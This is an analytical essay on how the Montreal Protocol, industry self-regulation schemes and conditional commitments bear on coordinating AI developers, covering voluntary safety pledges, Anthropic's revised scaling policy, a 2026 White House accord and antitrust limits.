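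Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. They met both conditions in time. Because the second condition was based on consumption, the first members had to include large users. But only a country with more than a third of the world's consumption could have blocked the treaty alone, whereas any one of 44 states can block the test-ban treaty.

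The *Montreal Protocol* cut CFCs in stages. Under its original text (FCDO, 1990), no member could consume more CFCs in a year than it had in 1986, starting in the seventh month after the treaty took effect. A later stage halved that limit. Members can also tighten the limits by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

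Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, so their exemption had an end date, unlike the one for veteran hockey players. *Who will win the ozone game?* nevertheless calls the delay a source of instability, perhaps because a country could use the extra years to build more CFC factories and would then have more to lose by stopping. From 1990 rich countries also paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covered poorer countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to the economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

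### How trade limits changed the choice

The treaty banned trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Barrett argues that this gave countries a strong reason to join. A country that stayed out could not sell refrigerators containing CFCs to any member, and its remaining market shrank each time another country joined. The treaty also limited each member's consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not meet its limit by closing its factories and importing the same amount of CFCs.

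Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Barrett thinks other countries believed the threat because members would have gained by carrying it out, since CFC production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a numerical example of this kind of link. Five countries each start with 5 points and decide whether to join an agreement to cut pollution. Each country that joins gives up 5 points, and every country, including the one that joined, gains 2. Free trade with each partner is worth 3 points. If the agreement includes trade limits, members and non-members lose the benefit of trading with each other.

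| Other countries that join | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, with trade limits | Stay out, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Without them, a country gains 3 points by staying out, however many others join. A country facing trade limits does better by joining once three others have, and each country gets 22 points if all join and 17 if none do. The limits also make a failed attempt worse for those who join, since a country that joins with only one other gets 7 points.

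### Did cheap substitutes do most of the work?

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other reasons for the treaty's success. The problem was easy to explain, scientists agreed on its cause, and reasonable substitutes for CFCs existed. Most countries expected to benefit overall, and some influential ones had reason to act even if nobody else did, so they didn't face a prisoner's dilemma.

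Barrett accepts part of this explanation and calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. The treaty created a market for the replacements as it closed the one for CFCs, so these companies could hope to profit from the ban.

Cheap substitutes explain why the leading countries were willing to start, but not why one country's decision would depend on how many others had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner which found that, because of the trade ban, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. This is good evidence that the trade ban mattered, though nobody can know how many countries would have joined without it.

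The two explanations are also compatible. In the five-country example, a country that stays out when all the others have joined loses 12 points of trade and saves only 3 points by not cutting pollution. If cutting pollution took 10 more points, staying out would save 13, and the trade limits would no longer be enough to make the country join. The ban on trade in CFC products could probably bring in reluctant countries only because substitutes had already made the cuts cheap.

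### The return of CFC-11

The treaty requires members to report how much they produce, and reported production of CFC-11, one of these chemicals, had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but those leaks should have dwindled. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) showed that after 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast as before.

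Two other measurements suggested that someone was emitting more CFC-11. Most industry is in the northern hemisphere, and its air takes time to mix with the southern hemisphere's, so new emissions raise the northern concentration first. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50 per cent. At an observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with unusually high CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial chemicals common in emissions from eastern Asia.

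Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, though changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of that. To be the source, old foam would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 in secret.

A year later, Krummel, Dunse and colleagues (2019) reported in *Eastern China pinpointed as source of rogue ozone-depleting emissions* that 40 to 60 per cent of the increase came from eastern China. Scientists had used wind data to trace polluted air back from monitoring stations in the region. The main sources were in Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also tested foam from three Chinese companies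 and found CFC-11 in every sample. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* suggests that some foam makers may not have wanted to switch to newer substitutes.

Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories, and emissions soon fell. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the estimates below.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
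|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| The years of high emissions, from 2014 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The 2018 discovery probably helped, but production in eastern China may have begun to fall in 2017, before the findings were published. The cheating was small compared with what the treaty had achieved. World emissions of CFC-11 had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, some 27 times the later increase.

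Members' reports had not revealed the cheating, so the treaty depended on measurements that the cheaters could not control. The measurements were slow, and more than five years passed between the start of the increase and its announcement. They could identify provinces but not individual factories, so someone had to inspect on the ground. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations. Exposure also came too late to undo much of the harm. NOAA estimates that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of the illegal CFC-11 remained in products such as foam and will slowly escape.

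### A promise that binds only if everyone signs

The Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force clause let a country ratify without the risk of being the only one required to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. AI developers could get the same protection from a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only once a stated set of others have made the same promise.

Suppose six developers are considering a cap on training. Each developer that keeps the cap reduces the danger for everyone, which is worth 3 to every developer, including itself, but it loses 10 in business. If all six keep the cap, each gains 8. If only one keeps it, that developer loses 7, so nobody wants to go first.

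Now suppose each developer can sign a promise that takes effect only when all six have signed. If any of the others refuses, a developer that has signed owes nothing and gets zero, just as it would have without signing. If the other five sign, its own signature raises its payoff from zero to 8. Since signing can help a developer and can't hurt it, the developer no longer needs to guess what the others will do.

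A conditional offer works only if the other parties want the deal. Barrett recalls that European governments went to the Kyoto climate talks in 1997 offering to cut their emissions by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same. The others refused, and Europe settled for 8 per cent. An earlier European plan for a carbon tax, with a similar condition, also failed. The conditions protected Europe from having to act alone, but they gave other countries no reason to join.

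Even developers that want the deal may hold out for better terms. When all six must sign, each has a veto, and the last to sign could demand up to 40, which is everything the other five stand to gain. If two developers each demand 20, the other four cannot meet these demands, which total 40, from their combined gain of 32, and a deal worth 48 in total fails.

Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol, which also needed enough ratifications to take effect. After the United States decided not to ratify, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their land and forests absorbed. They got the credit and joined, but the treaty did less for the climate as a result.

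The other problem is cheating after everyone has signed. A developer that secretly breaks the cap while the other five keep it gets 15 instead of 8. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 14 to deter cheating. If they catch one in ten, it must be more than 70.

The penalty also has to be one that a cheater cannot escape. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next period's limit needed that country's consent, so the country could demand a looser one. Barrett contrasts this with trade law, under which the injured country imposes the penalty itself.

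*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies a more flexible promise, in which each country agrees to cut its emissions further in proportion to what others do. Such promises can improve on everyone acting separately if they are binding, but not if all the countries are free to break them.

### How many should have to sign?

Requiring fewer signatures makes the cap easier to bring into force but gives developers a reason to stay out. The table continues the six-developer example and assumes each developer has a 90 per cent chance of signing, independently of the others.

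| Signatures required | Chance of getting them | Gain to each member if exactly that many sign | Gain to each developer outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 89% | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 53% | 8 | Nobody is outside |

If the threshold is four, a developer that expects four others to sign gets 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining. All six may reason this way, so the 98 per cent in the table is probably too high. If the threshold is six, no developer can stay out and still benefit from the cap, but any one of them can block it.

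*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that economists call an agreement stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In this example, an agreement with no threshold and no penalties is stable at four members. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by keeping the cap, so they would drop it too, and the one that left would get nothing. A fifth member could leave without ending the cap, because the other four would still gain by keeping it. With the payoffs in Barrett and Dannenberg's model and no trade limits, the stable number is three, however many countries there are.

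A rule that ends the agreement if anyone leaves could keep all six developers in, provided they believe it will be enforced. But if one left, the other five would still gain 5 each by continuing, so they would be tempted to ignore the rule. A developer thinking of leaving may expect this and leave.

Penalties for outsiders would make a low threshold safer. If each of four members could deny an outsider something worth 3, such as access to chips or customers, the outsider's gain would fall from 12 to zero, and it would do better to join. The threshold could therefore be set at the number of members beyond which everyone else wants to join. Barrett and Dannenberg note that a country can't lose by signing such an agreement, because the agreement takes effect only when there are enough members to attract the rest.

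They tested this with groups of five students. In some groups, any one player could impose trade limits on everybody, and each player could then join or stay out. In others, the limits took effect only if enough players voted for them, and those who voted for them then had to join for five rounds. The threshold was three votes when trade was worth a lot, as in the payoff table above, and four when it was worth less.

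| Value of trade | How trade limits took effect | Groups that tried them, out of 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One player's vote | 19 | 15 coordinated well and 4 failed |
| High | Three votes | 19 | Almost all coordinated well |
| Low | One player's vote | 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Low | Four votes | 15 | They coordinated successfully |

Groups with a threshold were slower to try the limits but did better overall. Some of that success came from the experiment's rules, which required players who voted for the limits to follow them. Real signatories might break their commitments, so the experiment is better evidence about how to start an agreement than about how to enforce one.

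### Two industries that policed themselves

AI developers might prefer to police themselves rather than wait for a treaty. Two American industries tried this after disasters. Chemical companies set up a scheme with almost no penalties, while nuclear operators set up one backed by a regulator and insurers.

The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not say how much pollution a company had to cut, each company assessed its own progress,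 and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox examined emissions of 246 toxic chemicals from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

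The study was not an experiment, and Responsible Care may have led non-members to improve too, for instance by raising the public's expectations, in which case the study would understate its benefit. But a scheme that requires little proof attracts companies with something to hide, because joining makes them look careful. The association later tightened its rules. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits King and Lenox's research with contributing to the scheme's reform.

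Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each plant. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the companies supported INPO because they recognised that what one of them did affected them all, and they gave it authority to press individual members to change.

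INPO could also turn to the NRC when a member resisted. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

The nuclear companies also had money at stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance covers, the owners of every reactor must contribute. The commentator Jack Devanney thinks this shared liability drove them to create INPO, but he probably exaggerates its role at the start. In 1979 each owner's contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, and Congress raised it to $63 million only in 1988. Fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support may have mattered more initially. Devanney also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would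 make insurers gatekeepers, much like the browser makers that refused SHA-1 certificates.

American reactors became more reliable, producing 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused, because there were no non-member operators to compare with and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care, in its early form, did not.

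A regulator can also be too weak to help. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO argued that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had given in to the nuclear industry. By POGO's count, the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change.

### What would carry over to AI?

Conditional signatures would be the easiest device for AI developers to copy, if antitrust law allowed the agreement. They would suit a cap on training better than a measure that is useful even if only one company adopts it, such as admitting outside evaluators.

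The Montreal Protocol's ratification threshold would fit AI less well. The protocol required ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of CFC consumption, and an AI treaty could require it from governments that control two-thirds of the world's advanced chips. But a country that used 5 per cent of the world's CFCs could do only about 5 per cent of the damage, while a developer with 5 per cent of the chips might eventually build a dangerous model by itself. An AI threshold would have to include everyone capable of building such a model, which would give each of them more power to block the treaty by refusing to join.

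Developers and governments could copy the two-thirds vote for tightening limits, since a cap on training has to come down as algorithms improve. Starting with a freeze at the size of today's largest training runs would also require developers to give up less than an immediate cut would.

Trade restrictions could apply to chips, which Scher and colleagues already propose denying to countries outside their treaty. But chip makers would lose sales, and a country with enough chips of its own would have less to fear. It could also retaliate by withholding something that members need. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation raises the number of members needed before the rest want to join. Barrett adds that tougher penalties can lead governments to demand weaker limits to avoid being penalized.

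AI rules would be harder to verify than the ban on CFC-11. The gas spread around the world and stayed in the air for decades, so scientists could measure it without entering a factory. A secret training run leaves no such trace. Inspectors would also have to find it sooner. The foam makers added a modest amount to the world's emissions during a five-year delay in detection, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

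Shared liability might give developers a reason to watch one another. Suppose six developers must each pay 20 after a serious accident at any of them. One could gain 7 by breaking a safety rule, which would make an accident 5 percentage points more likely. Its own expected payment would rise by only 1, so it would still break the rule. But the other five would lose a total of 5, so they would gain by paying less than that for an inspector who could prevent the violation. As with INPO, the inspector would need a regulator with the power to stop the work. Liability would also do little to prevent a disaster that left nobody to collect the money.

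The most important difference between the Montreal Protocol and a limit on training larger models is that CFCs had a substitute. A company that stopped making CFCs could sell a replacement to the same customers, and the Multilateral Fund only had to pay for poorer countries to convert. A developer that stops training larger models has no equally powerful product to sell instead, so compensation would have to cover its lost profits, and governments might also want payment for giving up a military advantage. Rules that leave the product largely unchanged, such as marking AI-generated content or testing a model before release, are closer to the Montreal Protocol because a developer can comply and still sell its best model.

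## How far have AI developers moved together so far?

Sixteen AI companies have signed voluntary safety commitments that the White House drew up in 2023. Many developers have since signed other commitments, and in September 2026 the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace of development on the same day. But a chief executive's support for a slowdown doesn't commit the company to anything. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date does, though outsiders can't know that the company kept it until somebody checks.

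### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, share information about dangers, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

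*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it meeting by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of them scored zero, so the other five together met only eight of a possible fifteen indicators.

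A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had little to protect. The scores could also be too generous, because a company gets a point for a practice it would have adopted anyway. King and Lenox compared chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but this study has no such comparison, so it cannot show whether signing changed what companies did.

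Most of these commitments, such as protecting model weights, are useful even if only one company keeps them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how companies would behave under a training cap, which would burden them more and would work only if their rivals complied too.

The commitments also had no system for checking compliance. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep their promises to President Biden. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

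### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports.

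This resembles the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed a year earlier, but each company chose its own thresholds and promised to stop only its own model. If one company's model failed a test, the others could carry on with similar ones.

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 companies had not fully met the commitment by the deadline. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the tracker listed six companies as fully compliant and four as partly compliant.

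By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nvidia was a late addition, and appeared among the companies without one in an earlier version of METR's list. Six had published nothing: Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

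A company can keep the promise to publish a framework without limiting itself much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

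The frameworks' wording often leaves companies free to do as they like. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and many leave unclear who makes the final decision. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Several judge their risk by comparison with their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues point out could lower standards across the industry. If each company promises only to be no more dangerous than the others, all of them can become more dangerous without breaking that promise.

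### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to these companies whether or not they sign. Following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

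By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 at the start, so a few seem to have left the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

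Most of the leading Western developers quickly signed the code, probably because signing made it easier to meet an existing legal duty. A company gets that benefit even if none of its rivals sign, so Meta's refusal did not stop the code from working for the others.

The code's safety chapter also requires the companies it covers to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company such as Mistral could therefore satisfy the regulator without publishing the framework it promised at Seoul. Competitors would then be unable to check whether the company was following its framework, although the regulator could.

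### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

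Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic also expected that it could not provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. It hoped that by the time AI reached those levels, the danger would be obvious, and governments and rivals would act with it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that the levels were harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the models were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. Without clear evidence, Anthropic could not persuade others to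 act.

Governments had also become more interested in competing at AI than in making it safe. And some safeguards seemed beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competitors were a further reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The policy concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science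 officer, as telling Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review the report in some circumstances. It says it will follow the industry-wide recommendations where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

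That last promise is a conditional commitment, but its condition is vague. Six developers that sign a contract can count the signatures, but Anthropic has to judge what its rivals are doing internally. It could honestly say for years that it was not confident enough. Evaluators inside the other companies would make it easier for Anthropic to become confident, and harder for it to use a lack of confidence as an excuse.

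In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. On the day of the change, one defender had argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might withdraw important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The defender also admitted that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was binding.

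Both have a point. The models of racing described earlier support Anthropic's view that a company can lose a great deal by stopping alone, and a company that expects to break a promise is better off saying so beforehand. But the promise gave competitors some reason to think Anthropic would hold back if they did. Anthropic withdrew it before the situation it feared had arisen, which makes its next promise less convincing to a rival deciding whether to risk slowing down.

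The index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. So by mid-2026, four leading developers had moved in the same direction, towards weaker promises. There is no sign that they planned this together. They didn't need to, because when every company may relax its rules if a rival does, one company doing so gives the others a reason to follow.

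Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and that its reviewers include prominent people who share its concerns. Their grades for AI companies, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, are partly a matter of opinion. The changes to the companies' safety pledges are easier to check because the companies publish the pledges.

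### One day in September

In July 2026 a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* argued for slowing down. The leading companies gave the idea much more attention on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his plan for outside evaluators, shared limits and agreements between governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the responses over the next nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed working through.

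So far, AI developers have moved together mostly by making statements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, and that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis made no specific promises in the posts Berkowitz quotes. None of the four agreed to a particular limit on how fast his company would improve its models.

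The statements may still have been useful, because speaking in public gave the four men something close to common knowledge of one another's views. But they gave up little by speaking, so readers cannot tell from the posts alone who was sincere.

Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A company gives up more by delaying a very large share sale than by writing a post, so the delay is better evidence that he meant what he said. But OpenAI could have other reasons to wait, and the delay doesn't prevent it from building new models as fast as before.

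David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, it would show that they wanted rules that protected them from competition, or that they were trying to influence the coming election. Whether a company acts alone is a fair test of its promise to admit evaluators, which it can keep by itself. But a company that refuses to slow down alone may still want a shared limit, just as a hockey player may want a helmet rule and play without a helmet until it passes.

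### The White House accord

On 5 May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). In August the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The public cannot judge the results of such tests without knowing what counts as a pass, though the government can learn a good deal from them.

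On 29 September, two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and six executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the main steps are for each company to set up internal controls, bring in an independent auditor to check whether they work, and form a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

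The accord's reported terms include no penalty for a company that breaks it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Critics objected to its vague wording and its reliance on self-policing. Some companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The White House announced dates afterwards (CNA, 2026).

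| Date | What the companies are to do | How the White House described it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | They "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that would, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways | They "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls | They "committed" |
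| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | They "will aim" to |

These dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good or can publish its findings. In early December none of the dates had passed, so the accord was still only a set of promises.

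Even if all six companies keep their commitments, the accord will not slow anyone down. Its reported terms do not limit the size of a training run or the speed of progress, or specify which test results should stop a release. The standards due in January are internal, so each company may be able to write its own. A company could also take any of the agreed measures alone. The accord is therefore closer to Amodei's first step than to his second, though auditors might eventually help companies check one another's compliance with a shared limit.

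Most of the other companies that signed the accord depend on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia, itself a signatory, could refuse to supply companies that ignored a common rule. The reported terms don't include a commitment to do so.

### Who has joined what

The memberships of these arrangements only partly overlap, as the table shows for eleven companies. The second column of answers uses METR's December 2025 list, and the third uses the Commission's September 2026 list.

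| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | Safety framework promised at Seoul | EU code | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Published | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Published | Not listed | Signed |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Published | Safety chapter only | Signed |
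| Microsoft | Signed | Published | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Amazon | Signed | Published | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | Promised but not published | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Not a signatory | Promised but not published | Not listed | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | Never promised | Not listed | Not a signatory |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have joined all four. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai. Microsoft and Amazon have not joined the accord, although both build models and rent out computing power to other developers. The Chinese companies' absence is the largest gap, because a shared limit added to the accord would not bind them.

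### What competitors may agree on

The accord avoids most antitrust trouble because each company is responsible for controlling itself, but a shared limit would be riskier. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

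A joint delay to new models closely resembles a restriction on output, and companies could want one for selfish reasons. Suppose three developers each spend $4 billion a year just to keep up with one another. If they agree to stop, each saves that money, whether or not the public is any safer. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American car makers of agreeing to delay introducing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting to such an agreement.

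Companies also cannot justify an agreement to limit competition simply by saying that competition in their industry is dangerous. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not overrule it. AI developers who argued that racing makes AI unsafe would be offering a similar defence, which courts might also reject.

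Competitors can still jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict them all. They can also share some information. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Companies can set common safety standards too, if the procedure is fair. The steel industry abused such a procedure in 1980 by packing a fire-safety association's meeting with its own recruits to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of a widely used building code. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied. A new AI company might make the same complaint if Anthropic and OpenAI designed a test for their own convenience.

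The law also allows companies to make similar decisions independently. If Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, a rival is free to do the same, as long as the two have not agreed on it. This route is slow, and it offers little assurance because either company can stop at any time. The companies would also have to be careful about making public offers to each other. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to suggest how a price war with its rival could end.

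Altman was right that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before working on safety. It can admit evaluators, test its models and delay its own releases without asking anyone. But Amodei wants a waiver for his second step, in which competitors would agree on how fast to go, and Altman's argument doesn't apply to that step.

If the waiver were only a statement from the Justice Department that it does not intend to sue, customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Customers can claim three times their losses, and some state attorneys general investigated the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Companies would therefore probably want Congress to pass the waiver as a law. They might also need separate approval in Europe, which has its own competition law.

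The Defense Production Act lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and the antitrust agencies then monitor the companies. In 2020, the government used the Act to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar scheme could let AI developers agree on limits on training but not on prices.

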